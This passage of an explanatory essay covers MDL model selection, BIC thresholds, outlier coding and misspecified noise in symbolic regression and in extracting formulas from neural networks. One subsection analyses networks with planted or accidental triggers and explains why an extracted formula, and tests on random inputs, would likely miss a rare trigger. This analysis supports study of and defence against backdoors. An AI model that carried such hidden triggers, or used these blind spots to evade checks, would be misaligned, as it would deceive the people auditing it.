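| AIC | any number | 16% | 1.65 |
| BIC | 100 | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| BIC | 10,000 | 0.24% | 5.2 |
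| BIC | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 7.7 |

The rule does worst when the real effect is close to the threshold, because it still often deletes effects of that size, and deleting them adds more error than deleting smaller ones. This is the one-parameter version of the poor predictions that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found around their transition. A rule that is sure to settle on the simple value when that value is correct needs a threshold that grows without limit, and its worst-case error then grows without limit too.

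In *Can the Strengths of AIC and BIC Be Shared?* (2005), Yuhong Yang proved that if a procedure picks the true model with a probability that approaches one as data accumulate, its worst-case prediction error must shrink more slowly than the best achievable rate. This holds even for rules that adapt their penalty to the data. Yang also showed that Bayesian averaging over models doesn't reach the best rate.

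The theorem concerns the worst-case effect size at each sample size, which shrinks as the sample grows. It is about 0.03σ with 10,000 points and about 0.0035σ with a million. With enough data, BIC keeps any effect of fixed size and then predicts about as well as possible. So the theorem matters most to someone with a fixed amount of data who does not know how small the effects of interest are.

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, trace part of BIC's slowness to what they call the catch-up phenomenon. It is easiest to see in the prequential code, in which the receiver predicts each item from the ones before it. Suppose the true effect is 0.03σ. With few points, a fitted parameter is so imprecise that leaving it out gives better predictions. The longer formula starts to predict better after about 1,100 points. But the total description length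 also includes everything the longer formula lost earlier, and it does not make up that loss until about 10,300 points. In between, the standard criterion selects the formula that now predicts worse.

Their remedy, the switch distribution, encodes the first part of the data with one model and the rest with another, using a few extra bits to specify where the switch occurs. A model that has recently begun to predict better therefore no longer has to make up all of its early loss. They claim that under broad conditions the method both identifies the true model and reaches the optimal rate of convergence, which resolves the dilemma.

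Grünwald and Teemu Roos are more cautious in their later review, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). They write that the method is consistent but predicts optimally only to within a factor of order log log n, which "almost" solves the problem. Yang's theorem allows no more than this. The method still improves on BIC, which falls short by a factor of order log n. For a million points, the natural log is 13.8 and its log is 2.6, though the constants in front of these factors also matter.

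Researchers who snap a network can avoid some of the conflict, because they don't have to use the same formula to state the law and to make predictions. They can report 2 as the probable law and keep predicting with 1.9998, or with the network itself.

### More data lower the threshold

Defenders of MDL can answer that these deletions are temporary. As the sample grows, the threshold rises slowly in standard errors, but the standard error shrinks much faster. The smallest effect that survives falls from 0.21σ at 100 data points to 0.0037σ at a million. With enough data, any real effect of fixed size survives, as long as it affects the predictions and is among the candidates.

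In the meantime, the rule's deletions also do little harm to predictions under the same conditions, such as next month's readings from the same instrument. With 10,000 points, removing an effect right at the threshold raises the mean squared error by about 0.09%.

The defence relies on a penalty that grows no faster than log N. A fixed saving of 32 bits meets this condition, so it only delays the point at which a real effect is kept. Some programs instead apply a cutoff to coefficient size, and more data may not help them. SINDy, which picks a few terms from a library, removes every coefficient below a cutoff and refits the rest. Gallo and colleagues ran it with a cutoff of 0.05 on noise-free data from a simple atmospheric model that had settled into a small, repeating cycle. On a scale where 1 means that every term and coefficient is right, the score levelled off at about 0.64 by 700 data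 points and was no higher at 10,000.

The data were good enough for SINDy to score a perfect 1 from about 30 data points onwards, once Gallo and colleagues removed another setting that pulls coefficients towards zero and adjusted the cutoff using their knowledge of the true equations. Noise removed most of this gain. With 5,000 points and 2% noise, the adjusted cutoff scored 0.60 and the usual one 0.45. A much lower cutoff of 0.01 scored 0.21 because it let in too many false terms, so lowering the cutoff is not a safe general way to recover deleted effects.

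Collecting more points also doesn't reduce an error that all of them share, and the threshold formula accounts only for independent noise. If an instrument reads 0.01% too high, the average of a million readings will still be about 0.01% too high, and a relativistic correction of 0.0075% will be lost in the calibration error.

Waiting for more data does little for someone who has to decide now. A correct network for Dyck-2 would have scored better than Abudy and colleagues' network only with about 19 times as many strings. By the time the noise reached 10^−3, AI Feynman 2.0 could no longer recover two of its 100 formulas.

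### How to find a deleted term

The residuals, the errors left over after snapping, are the first place to look for a real effect that the formula misses. In the kinetic energy example with 2,000 points near 0.01c, the classical formula has the shortest description by a wide margin. Yet the measured energies exceed its predictions by 0.0075% on average, with a standard error of 0.0022%. This difference of 3.4 standard errors is large enough to deserve a second look, but too small to offset the added description length of a longer formula.

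The total description length already accounts for all the evidence in the residuals. Examining the residuals still helps because a researcher can test for one specific pattern without adding the bits needed to encode every symbol of a new formula. Someone who tries many patterns has to correct for the number of tries, just as with fractions.

Pooling the residuals of separate experiments also helps. Suppose ten ball worlds have the same slight drag, and in each the deviation is 2.5 standard errors. A program that snaps each world separately will probably delete the drag in most or all of them. Pooled, the ten deviations amount to 7.9 standard errors, which exceeds even the threshold of 6.7. The AI Physicist snaps its theories before it merges them, so it would lose this evidence. Comparing the unsnapped coefficients first would preserve it.

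Even a clear pattern in the residuals may not identify the missing term. If all the electrons move at exactly 0.01c, the formula 0.5000375mv² fits their energies just as well as the relativistic formula. The two explanations can be distinguished only if the speeds vary, because the percentage error from ignoring relativity grows with v², while the percentage error from a wrong coefficient is the same at every speed.

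This is why measurements under new conditions usually help more than additional measurements under the old ones. Gallo and colleagues show this for gravity and a spring-like force, which produce identical motion on a circular orbit. On a nearly circular orbit, the evidence that distinguishes them grows with the square of the variation in distance, so one sample from an orbit whose distance varies by 10% provides about as much evidence as 100 samples from one that varies by 1%.

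The best test of a deleted term uses conditions where the term would be large if it existed. In 1964 William Bertozzi timed electrons with known kinetic energies of 0.5 million electronvolts and more. At 0.5 million, mv²/2 predicts a speed of 1.4 times that of light, while Einstein's formula predicts 0.86. Bertozzi measured about 0.87. The error in mv²/2 is so large that the extra bits needed for Einstein's formula hardly matter.

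## Are badly predicted points noise or a second law?

Drag and relativity shift every prediction a little. Other effects can be large but confined to a few points, which the main formula predicts badly. Those points may be bad measurements, or they may follow a second law. Whether a program finds that law depends partly on how many bits it uses to encode large errors.

### The pull of a large error

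In Wu and Tegmark's scheme, an error u takes ½ log₂(1 + (u/ε)²) bits. The slope of this cost is the pull that a data point exerts on the fit, and it is proportional to

u / (ε² + u²).

The pull grows until u = ε and then fades, whereas under squared error it is proportional to u and keeps growing. The table scales both so that the pull at u = ε is 1.

| Error | Pull under the logarithmic cost | Pull under squared error |
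|---|---|---|
| 0.1ε | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ε | 1 | 1 |
| 10ε | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100ε | 0.02 | 100 |

When all errors are well above ε, minimising the bits amounts to minimising the geometric mean of the squared errors instead of their ordinary average. This is why the AI Physicist's training concentrates on predictions that are already good.

Suppose nine readings of a constant are 2 and the tenth is 12. Least squares gives 3, which matches none of them. The logarithmic cost with ε = 0.01 gives 2.000001. This cost also has a second, shallower minimum near 12, so a search that started there would fit the odd reading and fit the other nine poorly. Starting with a large ε, as the AI Physicist does, avoids this because the fit begins near 3.

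Statisticians get similar behaviour from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that huge errors are fairly common. Encoding an error u from a Cauchy distribution of scale ε takes log₂(1 + (u/ε)²) bits plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is twice Wu and Tegmark's description length for the error, so both give the same fitted parameters for a given formula and a fixed ε. But any change in the data bits is twice as large under the Cauchy code, so a snap that saves 10 model bits may add at most 5 data bits by Wu and Tegmark's measure.

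The factor of two also determines whether the description lengths form a valid code. Wu and Tegmark's description length corresponds to a probability density proportional to 1/√(1 + (u/ε)²). The area under that curve is infinite, so no code for errors of unlimited size can have these lengths. If errors cannot exceed 4 units, the width of the box in the ball worlds, adding about 5.6 bits per error makes the lengths valid at ε = 2^−32. Every formula would need the same extra bits, so comparisons between formulas would not change.

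### What the fit gains

Udrescu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the curve ax³/(e^(x/b) − 1), which has the shape of Planck's radiation law. The true values of a and b are both 1, but the data contain outliers. Least squares bends the curve towards the outliers and gives a ≈ 0.89 and b ≈ 1.056. Minimising the average number of error bits recovers a = b = 1. This matters for snapping because 0.89 and 1.056 are much closer to 8/9 and 19/18 than to 1.

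In Udrescu and colleagues' program, some outliers come from the neural network itself. The network can be inaccurate where it had little training data or has to extrapolate, and a formula should not be adjusted to fit those errors. The researchers add that noise and systematic errors are unlikely to follow a simple formula. That assumption is reasonable for the network's fitting errors, but it fails if a second law governs the outlying points.

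### Small regions in the ball worlds

The AI Physicist allows for more than one law by training several theories at once, but it uses fixed thresholds instead of bit counts to decide when to look for another theory and when to delete one. It looks for a new theory only when an existing one covers at least 30% of the examples and at least 5% of those covered examples have a squared error above 2 × 10^−6. It keeps the new theory if the total loss falls. It deletes any theory that covers less than 0.5% of the examples.

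Each ball world supplies about 3,200 training examples. The smallest group that can prompt a new theory therefore has about 48 examples, and a theory with fewer than 16 is removed. A law can also go undetected if the errors it causes are below the error threshold. For example, a patch with 2% drag would change the next position by at most 0.0005 at the ball's highest starting speed, giving a squared error of at most 2.5 × 10^−7, which is below the threshold.

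The ball worlds do contain small regions with laws of their own, at the moments when the ball bounces or crosses into another quadrant. Suppose the ball is moving freely towards the wall at x = 2 and its last two positions were 1.97 and 1.99. Without the wall it would reach 2.01, so it bounces and ends up at 1.99. The law for such a step is

x(t+2) = 4 − 2x(t+1) + x(t).

The numbers in the formula for the bounce are exact integers, like those in the law of free motion, and take 4.9 bits in Wu and Tegmark's scheme. The condition for using the formula, that 2x(t+1) − x(t) exceeds 2, takes another 4.2 bits. The law of free motion misses the bounce by 0.02, and encoding that error takes 26 bits at ε = 2^−32, so by this count a single bounce would justify the extra formula.

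Wu and Tegmark report that the program typically solved the large regions but sometimes failed in the small ones, where it had too little data. It also could not produce such a short condition, because it simplifies only the prediction functions and leaves the classifiers as neural networks. They propose simplifying the classifiers too, for example by looking for flat boundaries.

Wu and Tegmark defend leaving the small regions out of their accuracy figures by showing how to find the boundaries afterwards. A separate procedure extrapolates the ball's path forwards from before a bounce or a crossing between regions, and backwards from after it. If the two paths meet, the meeting point is on a boundary. The ball bounced if they meet at an angle, and otherwise it crossed into another region. The procedure fails only in the rare cases when two of these events happen in quick succession.

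This is a good defence for walls and borders, where the laws on either side largely determine what happens. A small patch with its own force field would be different, because the laws outside would not determine the ball's path through it.

### When a second formula pays for itself

Suppose 5 points in 100 follow a second law, and the first formula's error on each takes 32 bits to encode. A second formula that predicted them perfectly would save 160 bits. MDL keeps the second formula if it and the boundary of the region where it applies take fewer than 160 bits in total. Any errors that remain under the second formula reduce the saving.

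The snapped gravity law in the AI Physicist's example took 55.6 bits. The sender could list the five points instead of describing a boundary, which takes 26 bits because there are about 75 million ways to pick five points out of 100. The total of 82 bits is well within the budget. A list can't be used to predict where the second law will apply next, so a boundary is more useful even if it takes a few more bits. Before snapping, the same gravity law took 212.7 bits and would have been too long. A program that rejects second laws before trying to snap them can therefore lose some that are worth keeping.

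With 1,000 points and 50 exceptions, the possible saving rises to 1,600 bits, while the second formula stays the same length. More data therefore favour the second law under MDL, but they make no difference to a threshold on the share of points a law covers. The AI Physicist would delete a theory that covered 0.4% of a million examples, even though describing the law for those 4,000 examples could save 128,000 bits.

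The figure of 32 bits per point assumes almost noiseless data. Because a point's description length grows with the logarithm of its error, saving 32 bits means making the error about four billion times smaller. Noisy measurements make the saving much smaller. If ε equals the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and the first formula misses the exceptional points by 10σ, the correct second formula saves only about 3 bits per point. About 27 such points are then needed to offset 82 bits.

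If the code instead assumes normal noise, missing a point by 10σ adds 72 bits, so two such points are enough to justify a second formula. The logarithmic code length keeps the exceptional points from distorting the first formula, but it also discards most of the evidence that they follow a second law. With the normal code, however, two erroneous readings could justify a formula that fits nothing else.

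### A network with a rare trigger

When a researcher compares a formula with a network instead of with measurements, noise rarely explains a bad prediction, because the network normally returns the same output for the same input. Any mismatch larger than rounding error is therefore network behavior that the formula leaves out.

Suppose a network adds two numbers correctly unless the input contains a trigger, a pattern that makes it return something else. The network may have learned this by accident, or someone may have trained it to do so. A researcher tests a candidate formula on 100,000 random inputs, and recording each mismatch again takes 32 bits.

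| Share of inputs with the trigger | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample has none | Expected saving from describing the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 3,200 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 320 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 32 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 3.2 bits |

If describing the trigger and its effect takes 50 bits, MDL would normally include the description in the first two cases and leave it out in the last two. In the last case the sample probably contains no trigger, so plain addition fits every tested input exactly. No choice of code or precision floor would help, because the data bits measure only errors on tested inputs.

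The published tests of the AI Physicist, AI Feynman 2.0 and MIPS did not use networks with planted triggers, so they don't show whether an extracted formula or program would reproduce one. A program that omitted the trigger would pass MIPS's final check if no test example contained the trigger. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified networks they studied often went wrong on new inputs, which is a reason to expect such omissions.

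### When a wrong noise model adds terms

A wrong noise model can also leave a formula with too many terms. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data for which the correct curve was y = 0. For about half of the points, x was random between −1 and 1 and y was normal noise. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0). They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 with a standard Bayesian method that assumes the same noise level everywhere, so the noise model was misspecified for every candidate.

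With 100 points, the method clearly overfitted when the training data included the exact points, even though those points lie on the correct curve. It did well when trained on the noisy points alone.

Extra terms help the method because they imitate a difference in noise that the model leaves out. Every positive power of x is zero at x = 0, so polynomials with very different coefficients can agree there and disagree elsewhere. Averaging over them gives predictions that are precise at 0 and vague elsewhere, which matches the data. The average can therefore compress the data better than the best single candidate, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, even though the curve it predicts is worse.

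In the main experiment, only four of 50 possible predictors mattered. Over the first 100 points, the standard method's average squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. It recovered with more data, but took far longer with 100 possible predictors than with 50. When the noise was the same everywhere, the additional predictors did no harm. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems when the noise was uneven.

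Their repair, SafeBayes, gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. Standard Bayes has η = 1, and at η = 0 the method learns nothing. In a two-part code, the same change would mean minimising

model bits + η × data bits.

SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 in the polynomial example. At that rate, a term that takes 10 model bits has to save 25 data bits instead of 10. To choose η, SafeBayes predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It scores the average loss of the individual candidates, not the loss of their combined prediction, so a mixture that compresses better than its members doesn't get a better score for it. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion, which scores the combined prediction, failed.

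SafeBayes did far better than the standard method on the uneven data and only slightly worse in the same experiment with even noise. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their test case was "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same problem. The effect shrinks if the exact points have a little noise of their own.

A hidden second law could produce similarly uneven errors, since a single formula may fit one region almost exactly and miss badly in another. A program that assumes normally distributed noise with the same spread everywhere might add false terms, while one that penalizes errors logarithmically might ignore the region where the formula fits badly.

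In the experiment with 50 predictors, more data eventually solved the problem. Grünwald and Langford (2007) had already proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that more data is not always enough. In their setting, a classifier predicts whether a label is 0 or 1. Suppose one good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and each classifier in an infinite list of bad ones is wrong on 35%. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy 30% of examples, but on the hard 70% each is right only half the time, independently of the others.

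With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. Among the first 2^7,000 or so bad classifiers, one will probably get all the hard examples right by luck. Identifying that classifier takes about 7,000 bits, and it leaves no errors to encode. The good classifier takes only a few bits to identify, but stating which 2,000 examples it gets wrong takes about 7,200 bits. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples, so MDL keeps selecting a bad classifier however much data there is.

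The code assumes that a classifier's mistakes are equally likely on every example, which is false for the bad ones. Grünwald and Langford show that a different rule does find the best error rate in the long run. It minimises an upper limit on the true error rate,

training error rate + √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of examples. For the lucky classifier this comes to 0 + 0.49, and for the good one to 0.20 + 0.02, so the rule selects the good one.

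The proof requires an infinite list of classifiers and a prior that decreases slowly along that list. With a finite list, MDL would eventually select the good classifier. The result also applies to one common way of using MDL for classification, not to every version. But a search over formulas of any length also has an infinite list of candidates, so a researcher cannot assume that more data will correct a wrong noise model.

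### Clusters and targeted samples

The position of the rejected points is often the best clue to whether they are noise or follow a second law. Suppose a program rejects 5 of 100 points ordered by x. If the errors are random, the chance that all five are neighbours is about one in 780,000. Stating where a run of five begins takes 6.6 bits, while listing five arbitrary points takes 26. Five consecutive readings in time are weaker evidence of a second law, because a faulty sensor can produce them too. If the cause is a law, the bad predictions should return whenever the system comes back to the same conditions.

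The researcher can then take new measurements where the rejected points lie. If 5% of readings are bad, the chance that three new readings are all bad is one in 8,000. If a second law holds there, the first formula should fail on all three. A hundred new points in that region could save up to 3,200 bits, enough to justify a fairly long second formula. They would also raise the region's share of the data, which helps with programs that delete small theories.

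Repeated readings at the same setting can distinguish a second law from a region where the noise is larger. Noise scatters the readings on both sides of the first formula's prediction, while a second law shifts them all in the same direction.

A researcher can change a rejected input piece by piece until the network's output matches the formula again, which helps to isolate the trigger. Repeating the input unchanged would add no information if the network always gives the same output for it. If the sample contains no rejected inputs, the researcher can still search for inputs on which the network and the formula disagree. Such a search can find triggers that are common or easy to guess, but trying strings at random would almost certainly miss a trigger of ten random letters, since there are about 140 trillion possibilities.
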